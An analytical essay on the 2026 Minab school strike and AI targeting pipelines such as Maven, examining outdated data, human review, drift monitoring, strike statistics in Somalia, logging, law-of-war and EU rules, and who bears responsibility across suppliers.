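Just Security reports that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated agency data without checking it against current imagery. Software could enforce that check by blocking any record older than a set limit.

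Suppose 2 per cent of the military buildings on a map turn to civilian use each year. After nine years without an update, about 17 per cent of the entries will be wrong. If analysts have confirmed every entry within the past year, no more than about 2 per cent will be wrong. The right age limit for an entry depends on what it records. A lorry's recorded position may be useless after ten minutes, while a record of a building's use might stay reliable for months.

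The date also has to show when somebody last looked at the place. If the software uses the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake will make a nine-year-old entry look new. The limit should probably block the target instead of displaying a warning, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence on Iran. A block will also exclude some real targets until analysts reconfirm them.

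Software can check that sources are independent only if each record has an identifier for its original source and every copy keeps that identifier. It can then count two listings with the same origin as one piece of evidence. If a record's origin is missing, the cautious rule is to assume that the record is a copy. In the example of the two databases, the operator's screen would then show a 10 per cent risk of error even if the true risk was 1.2 per cent, so she would sometimes reject or delay a sound target.

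Models don't come with such identifiers, but testers can look for shared mistakes. If two detectors are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 test images and their errors are unrelated, there should be about 10 images that both get wrong. If there are 60, the second detector adds much less than would be expected from its accuracy.

Passing uncertainty forward means giving later stages and the operator probabilities instead of plain labels. Suppose testing has shown that the lorry detector is right 83 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 0.83. If map entries go out of date at the assumed rate of 2 per cent a year, the nine-year-old entry also has about an 83 per cent chance of still being right. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is only 69 per cent, which is much less certain than the label "Probable missile launcher in a known military compound" suggests.

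Developers can also let the pipeline return no recommendation when its confidence is low or the inputs are unlike anything in the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, and the software withholds 300, including 70 of the wrong ones. Only 30 of the remaining 700 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Withholding 300 at random would remove about 30 wrong ones and leave the error rate at about 10 per cent. Withholding low-confidence candidates therefore helps only if mistakes are more common among them. It can miss a mistake caused by an outdated record if the software's confidence is high.

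### More AI to check the intelligence

After Minab, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

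Some of this resembles a proposal that The Decoder attributes to targeting experts, in which software compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and sends any anomaly to a person. In a case like Minab, the software would have had plenty of public information to check. Hudson notes that the school had a public website with photographs of its students.

Whether an added stage helps depends on what it catches and what people stop doing because of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and human reviewers would normally catch half, leaving 10. The army then adds an AI check.

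| AI check catches | Wrong targets left if reviewers work as before | Wrong targets left if reviewers stop looking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 16 |

An added stage does harm if people rely on it and it catches fewer mistakes than they caught before. The figures in the middle column also hold only if the software and the reviewers miss different mistakes. If both work from the same outdated file, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the check will add very little.

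False alarms matter as well. If the AI check catches 16 of the 20 wrong targets and also flags 5 per cent of the other 980, reviewers will receive 65 flags, of which 49 are mistaken. At half an hour each, they could examine all 65 targets properly in about 33 hours of staff time. Commanders in a hurry may still dismiss the flags, especially after several mistaken ones in a row.

Reporting on a US missile strike in Iran gives reason to worry that software will replace human checks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that investigators named staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that the cuts affected Central Command and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law in 2022 to help reduce civilian deaths.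 The Yeshiva World's list of changes includes better software and stricter procedures, but no new staff for this work.

Maven also can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a school and an analyst drops the target, the database may still list the building as a barracks. Anyone who later draws up a target list from the same database will have to catch the mistake again. To prevent this, whoever confirms the error needs a quick way to get the source record corrected, and the record's keeper needs a deadline for correcting it.

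The new checks are probably an improvement because they add current and public information that the old file lacked. But the reports of the changes include no figures on how many mistakes the checks catch or how many flags commanders override. Some defence officials still worry that bad intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

### Watching for drift instead of judging each target

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, would give operators a different job. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that overriding single decisions at the last moment is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat, and they have to judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. Developers can in principle build such cues into a model if they are systematic enough to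 guide a soldier. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

Any rule will miss some real threats or hit some harmless vans. Santoro wants the military to set the balance between these errors beforehand, through doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing, such as engagements that drift from the expected pattern.

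This would work best for things that people can count without knowing whether a strike was right. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended targets normally rest on a record more than a year old. Finding 20 in the next 100 would be more than three standard deviations above normal, so an operator could be fairly sure something had changed. At the pace of the first day in Iran, 100 targets would take under two and a half hours.

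Changes in the rate of wrong strikes are much harder to spot in time. If the rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, 500 strikes will produce about 20 wrong ones instead of 10. That difference is clear, but in Iran 500 strikes would have taken about 12 hours, and investigators often need far longer to establish whom a strike killed. One outdated entry among 1,000 targets would not appear as drift.

Santoro objects to overrides because an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses" can't reliably correct it under extreme time pressure. That seems right, but an operator with a fresh photograph does have more information. Santoro also asks why a person should handle a situation better than a model when the situation is too new for the model. One answer is that a person can often wait, or phone somebody who knows the place.

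Fixing the balance at the design stage has its own weakness, because nobody may revisit the choice when conditions change, as with Patriot's inherited bias towards shooting. Pattern monitoring could help by showing a crew that the system was labelling far more aircraft hostile than anyone expected. Pattern monitoring is therefore a useful addition to checks on single targets, but a poor substitute where people have the time and evidence to check each one.

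### Somalia before and after Maven

People outside the military can also look for patterns. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis produced with the news site The Intercept. Manson's book had revealed that American forces introduced Maven's computer vision at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article gives these figures.

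| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven was meant to enable more strikes, since its goals included finding more targets and finding them faster.

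The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence. If the share rose from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to 31 of 153, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Other things changed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. According to Bot Mutiny, the new article adds that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so they also cover part of the "before" period, and a simple comparison of the two periods can't separate the effects of these changes from Maven's.

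A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the number of strikes that Maven supported is classified. Shabibi therefore claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say, not that it caused the deaths. That conclusion is fair, but there were so few strikes that the data could have missed a modest improvement.

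The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars collects local reports and grades how well supported they are. Its archived page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that it graded "fair" or that American forces confirmed, and 244 to 407 if it includes every allegation. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign, so it presumably includes some incidents that the graded total leaves out. American forces had confirmed 5 civilian deaths.

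Bot Mutiny reports that the article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but its statement, as quoted, includes no numbers.

Repeating the analysis for current strikes would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that U.S. Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but that in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

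### Logs for a later inquiry

A log of whether Maven had contributed to each strike would have made the better study possible. Public statements are a poor substitute because, according to Airwars, the American military first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven in February 2024, more than six years after introducing it.

An inquiry into a single strike would need a more detailed log that records the version of each model, the inputs and their dates, the thresholds, what the operator saw, how long she looked at it, and any warnings she or her commander dismissed. The 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria shows why. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The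 military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. A complete log could show whether the software had labelled the vehicle a threat or had only detected a vehicle, which the commander then judged to be a threat. The two cases would need different fixes, because the first would point to a faulty model and the second to a human judgement.

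Logs must be kept for years, because new evidence about a strike can emerge long after it. In a report for early 2025, U.S. Africa Command described a new investigation into an airstrike in Somalia on 1 April 2018, which it had opened after civil society groups supplied new information. A military that deleted its logs after three years would have had none from the strike to examine.

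## What the law asks of the human, and who answers for a failure

Complete logs would show an investigator what people and software did before a strike, but she would also need a legal rule to judge it by. Very few of the rules that apply to layered pipelines require the operator to know why a model gave a particular output. The law of war mostly concerns whether the target was military and how hard the attacker tried to find out. European data protection law does require an explanation, but it gives that right to the person the decision affects.

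| Rule | What it requires | Insight into the model's reasoning? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The target must be military | No | Yes |
| Feasible precautions | Everything feasible to verify the target | Only where that is a feasible way to verify it | Yes |
| Weapons review | A finding on whether use would be unlawful | No, but knowledge of how the system behaves | Disputed |
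| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not for each output | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Draft UN text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Not for each output | Not if a person approves each target |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person able to change the decision, or safeguards for the person affected | Yes, for the person affected | Yes, if people rely heavily on the output |
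| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who know the system's limits and can override it | Partly | Yes, in high-risk civilian uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An account of the AI's role in a decision | Partly | Yes, in most high-risk civilian uses |

### Distinction and feasible precautions

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A yard therefore doesn't qualify today just because it was a depot nine years ago. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats this definition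 and the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds all states.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. These duties apply however the attacker found the target, including with a decision-support system.

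What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. An army that could display the date of a map entry with a few lines of code would struggle to argue that checking dates wasn't feasible. If a reliable tool for explaining a model's reasons one day became cheap and ready to use, ignoring it might likewise breach Article 57, though the evidence on today's methods makes that argument weak.

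Lavender is a harder case because Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one, but sets no percentage at which doubt begins. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong has some doubt about every name. Looking at the raw intelligence might have reduced that doubt, so the practice +972's sources described is hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible", whatever error rate one considers tolerable.

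### The legal assessment of Minab

The mistake at Minab was apparently an old database entry, so the case tests these rules without the complication of an opaque model. Just Security identifies two violations. The first is of distinction, because the school was not a military objective. That obligation does not depend on what the attacker believed, although the United States holds that a reasonable belief, held in good faith, is enough. The second is of precautions. The site was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images, so relying on a record that was years out of date fell short of "everything feasible". Just Security also says investigators should establish whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the two that followed.

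Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise rejects the idea of "a blameless mistake" and adds that a government responsible for such a violation owes full reparation, including compensation.

Lawyers disagree more about whether anyone committed a crime. Just Security argues that the war crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, so even a grossly negligent error would not qualify. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but adds that a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk. Bo considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue otherwise. Human Rights Watch also treats recklessness as sufficient.

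The mental state required for criminal responsibility depends partly on which body of law a court applies. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I to include recklessness but not negligence.

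Both analyses were written before CNN reported in July that commanders had approved strikes despite warnings about old intelligence. If that report is right, the facts look more like recklessness than negligence. Still, the alerts apparently concerned the age of the records and didn't mention a school. If map entries go out of date at 2 per cent a year, a commander who approves strikes on 100 sites last checked nine years ago should expect about 17 of them to be civilian, without knowing which. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that accepting such a rate amounts to recklessness about one particular school.

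Charging a superior for subordinates' crimes would also be difficult. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known of the crimes. Just Security describes a stricter test, in which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute reserves the conscious-disregard test for civilian superiors. Even under the "should have known" test, the subordinates must have committed a crime, which raises the question of intent again.

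According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code is therefore the more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it. The charge would suit a case in which one analyst should have updated the entry, but it is less suitable if, as an official told CNN, the failures went back years and involved many layers.

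None of these arguments depends on what went on inside a model. Bo also considers how the analysis would change if AI had been involved. Planners who use AI platforms can choose which datasets feed the recommendations, and the software can flag old data. Bo argues that failing to set this up properly would breach the duty to take precautions. On that view, the duty begins long before the operator sees a target and applies to the people who configure the pipeline.

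### Weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to know how a system behaves in the conditions in which the army will use it. They can learn this from realistic tests, but not from an explanation of a single output.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that draws up target lists doesn't injure anyone by itself, but a way of finding and ranking a thousand targets in a day could reasonably be called a method of warfare. The broader reading seems better, because otherwise a state could exempt the part of the system most likely to cause unlawful attacks just by adding a human approval step before the strike. Even on that reading, Article 36 sets no schedule for reviewing models again after they change.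 If the developers retrain the detector every month, lawyers have to decide which changes make it a new weapon.

### The American directive and the Geneva talks

According to the Department of Defense's official summary, Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. Together with "appropriate levels of human judgment", these requirements are close to Horowitz and Scharre's idea of control, which involves informed people and a tested machine. The requirements don't include knowing why the software classified a particular object as hostile.

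The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* covers only weapon systems, so the lorry pipeline would probably be exempt, no matter how many strikes followed from its recommendations.

Both points could change in the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June, which was due by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability, but he thought Congress should write human decision-making into law.

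According to NOTUS, a Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgement. Decision-support systems are used for planning, so this would close much of the gap in the directive. Arms Control Today adds that the bill requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". But the bill doesn't define appropriate judgement, so an army could claim that 20 seconds of judgement was appropriate.

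International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed in Geneva to start developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text later. Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one elsewhere.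 Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

The *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS is working from, would require states not to acquire autonomous weapons that they can't use in compliance with the law of war. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a pipeline whose operator approves every strike, even if the operator reviewed none of them.

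An earlier draft came closer to requiring insight into the computation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects to the experts' deletion of a requirement that the effects of these weapons be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. But even that requirement concerned a weapon's effects, which a commander can often explain without following the computation. In a United Nations transcript of the debate, one delegation argued that a system needs to be explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its use lawful. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, asks for "functional understanding", which is also much less than knowing why a network produced 0.83. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey asked for the record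 to state that the references to judgement and control add nothing to existing law.

### When a score counts as the decision

European civil law has dealt more directly with chains of models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still demand human intervention and contest the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidelines which state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

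In a pipeline, it may be unclear which stage makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score worked, the agency gave only a general outline, claiming trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank wouldn't know enough to explain it.

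In a welfare fraud case, the ruling would probably treat a contractor's flag as a decision if caseworkers stopped the payment in 95 of every 100 flagged cases, but probably not if they read the files and stopped it in 40. The ruling is less helpful when responsibility is spread more evenly. If an agency's model combines scores from four suppliers and none is decisive, it isn't clear that any supplier has made a decision.

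The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned what the person can find out. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't follow it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

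This rule comes closest of those in the table to requiring insight into the system's reasoning. The court essentially suggests a counterfactual explanation, and the words "actually applied" seem to rule out one that misrepresents how the system reached its decision. But a company at the end of a chain can produce a true counterfactual only if somebody can rerun its suppliers' stages. The right also comes too late to help an operator, since the person affected uses it after the decision.

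### Overseers and meaningful involvement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. "Interpret" could mean knowing what a score of 0.83 implies about the chance of error, or knowing what produced the score. The first reading is more plausible for a network whose own developers can't tell what produced its scores. Article 86 gives people affected by most high-risk uses a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

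Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must comply. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of high risk. The Act may help the welfare claimant, but it won't help the people near the lorry because it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

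Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two legal roles in Britain. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard that organisations must provide. The first role gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), says that managers and psychologists who help design a scoring model are not, on that basis alone, meaningfully involved in the scores it gives candidates. Data protection law therefore leaves less room than Davidovic does for control exercised in advance.

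*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a September 2026 report, found that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough. The committee said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

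The committee's standard is hard to meet, because people in experiments often followed a machine's wrong advice even after forming their own opinion. To meet it, an agency would have to give caseworkers evidence from outside the pipeline, and probably show it to them before the score. The model's reasons would be less useful, because they can also shape the caseworkers' views.

*TechDispatch* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This definition is useful because an auditor can measure the improvement by comparing results with and without the reviewer. A reviewer who approves every recommendation would fail, however carefully she read them, because she changes nothing. Many existing rules might also fall short of this standard. Crick cites a 2022 review by the legal scholar Ben Green,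 which found that 41 policies prescribing human oversight often assume abilities that evidence suggests people don't reliably have.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When a pipeline causes harm and everyone has followed the rules, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for everything it does.

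In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a person did it. In his view, blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and so is blaming the commander if the weapon really chose its own target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

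Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that society already handles similar cases. Engineers build bridges to an agreed standard of reliability. If a bridge falls because it didn't meet the standard, the builders are to blame, and if the standard was too low, whoever set it is. Sometimes a bridge that met an adequate standard falls anyway, and nobody is to blame. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued more broadly that people can still be asked to explain, repair and prevent harm that they couldn't have predicted in detail.

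These replies work well for the lorry detector. Its developers can't predict a particular error, but they can measure how often it errs, and an army that deploys it anyway has accepted that rate. A smaller gap remains over blame for single mistakes within the accepted rate. The comparison with bridges is weaker there, because the people who use a bridge also benefit from it, while those who live near the yard bear the pipeline's risk without any say in the standard.

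Decision support seems to avoid the gap because a person approves each strike, but that person may then take too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

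One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. An operator who reads "known military compound" is in much the same position, since the phrase shows what a database contains rather than what is in the yard.

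A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Stop Killer Robots welcomed a similar principle in the draft UN text, that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. Both statements are right about machines, but neither helps divide responsibility among people. If an inquiry stops at the operator because her click is the easiest to find in the log, the people who set the pace and removed the dates have no reason to change anything.

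### One bad output from four suppliers

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined the makers' accountability in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Modern systems often combine services from many organisations, each of which controls only part of the result. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an organisation can't see along the chain the "accountability horizon". A supplier may know its direct customer but not what that customer's customers do with its output.

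Suppose the lorry was carrying flour, and the strike killed its driver and the caretaker. Four firms supplied the detector, the fusion software, the map and the watch list, and an army team connected them. A different output from any one of the firms' products would have kept the lorry out of the queue. Everyone involved has a defence, though none is certain to succeed.

| Party | Defence | What would defeat it |
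|---|---|---|
| Detector firm | It achieved the agreed 95 per cent accuracy | It knew that accuracy was 55 per cent for lorries under tarpaulins at dawn and didn't tell the army |
| Fusion firm | The army specified 150 metres | It knew that this distance joined unrelated phones and kept quiet |
| Map firm | It supplied the date of the entry | Its contract required yearly checks |
| Watch-list firm | The phone's owner did work at the yard | It concealed that its only evidence against the yard was the map |
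| Army integration team | It built what commanders ordered | It deleted the dates and never tested the whole chain |
| Commander | The army had approved the system | He set a pace that left no time for checks |
| Operator | She acted on everything she was shown | She had that morning's image and didn't open it |

If all the defences succeed except the integration team's, none of the firms has broken its contract and the operator has done her job. The integration team is the strongest candidate to answer for the strike because only it could see that the dates had disappeared and that the map and the watch list relied on the same evidence. Under the tracing condition, the team should have included someone who understood the whole chain and accepted responsibility for it.

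Answering for a failure can mean explaining it, paying compensation or facing punishment, and a different party may do each. The integration team can explain. The state should pay, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and international law doesn't require anyone to identify which stage failed before it pays. Punishment is the least likely, because no one intended to kill civilians and Article 92 of the American military code applies only to uniformed personnel, which excludes the employees of all four firms.

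Victims' families would have little chance of suing those firms in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The fusion firm would easily qualify for this protection. The detector firm would qualify only if it had disclosed the 55 per cent. But no supplier has to warn of a danger that arises only from how the stages interact if none of them knows about it. Claims can also fail because they arise from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a case over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, including the claims against companies that helped build the ship's Aegis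 system.

In civilian cases, European law is shifting liability towards suppliers. A revised product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and, when several companies are liable, makes each answerable for the full damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive thus deals with opacity by shifting the burden of proof, so a claimant can win without explaining the model. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it could help a patient harmed by a diagnostic chain but not someone who had only lost a benefit.

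The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify or prevent harm. Its recommendations include a duty of due diligence on developers, Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. In the lorry pipeline, this principle would make the integration team mostly responsible for the missing dates, and the detector firm mostly responsible for weaknesses that only its own tests had revealed.

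Suppliers can also try to restrict what customers do with their products. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Its officials argued that the law already limits the armed forces, that a private company shouldn't be able to veto military operations, and that they had no interest in either use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to attack targets without a person involved, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A developer may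 know better than its customer where a model fails, which is a good reason to let it set some limits. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a supplier that can't see classified operations can hardly check that the customer is keeping to the terms. Anthropic's limit on weapons wouldn't have affected the lorry pipeline, because a person approves each strike.
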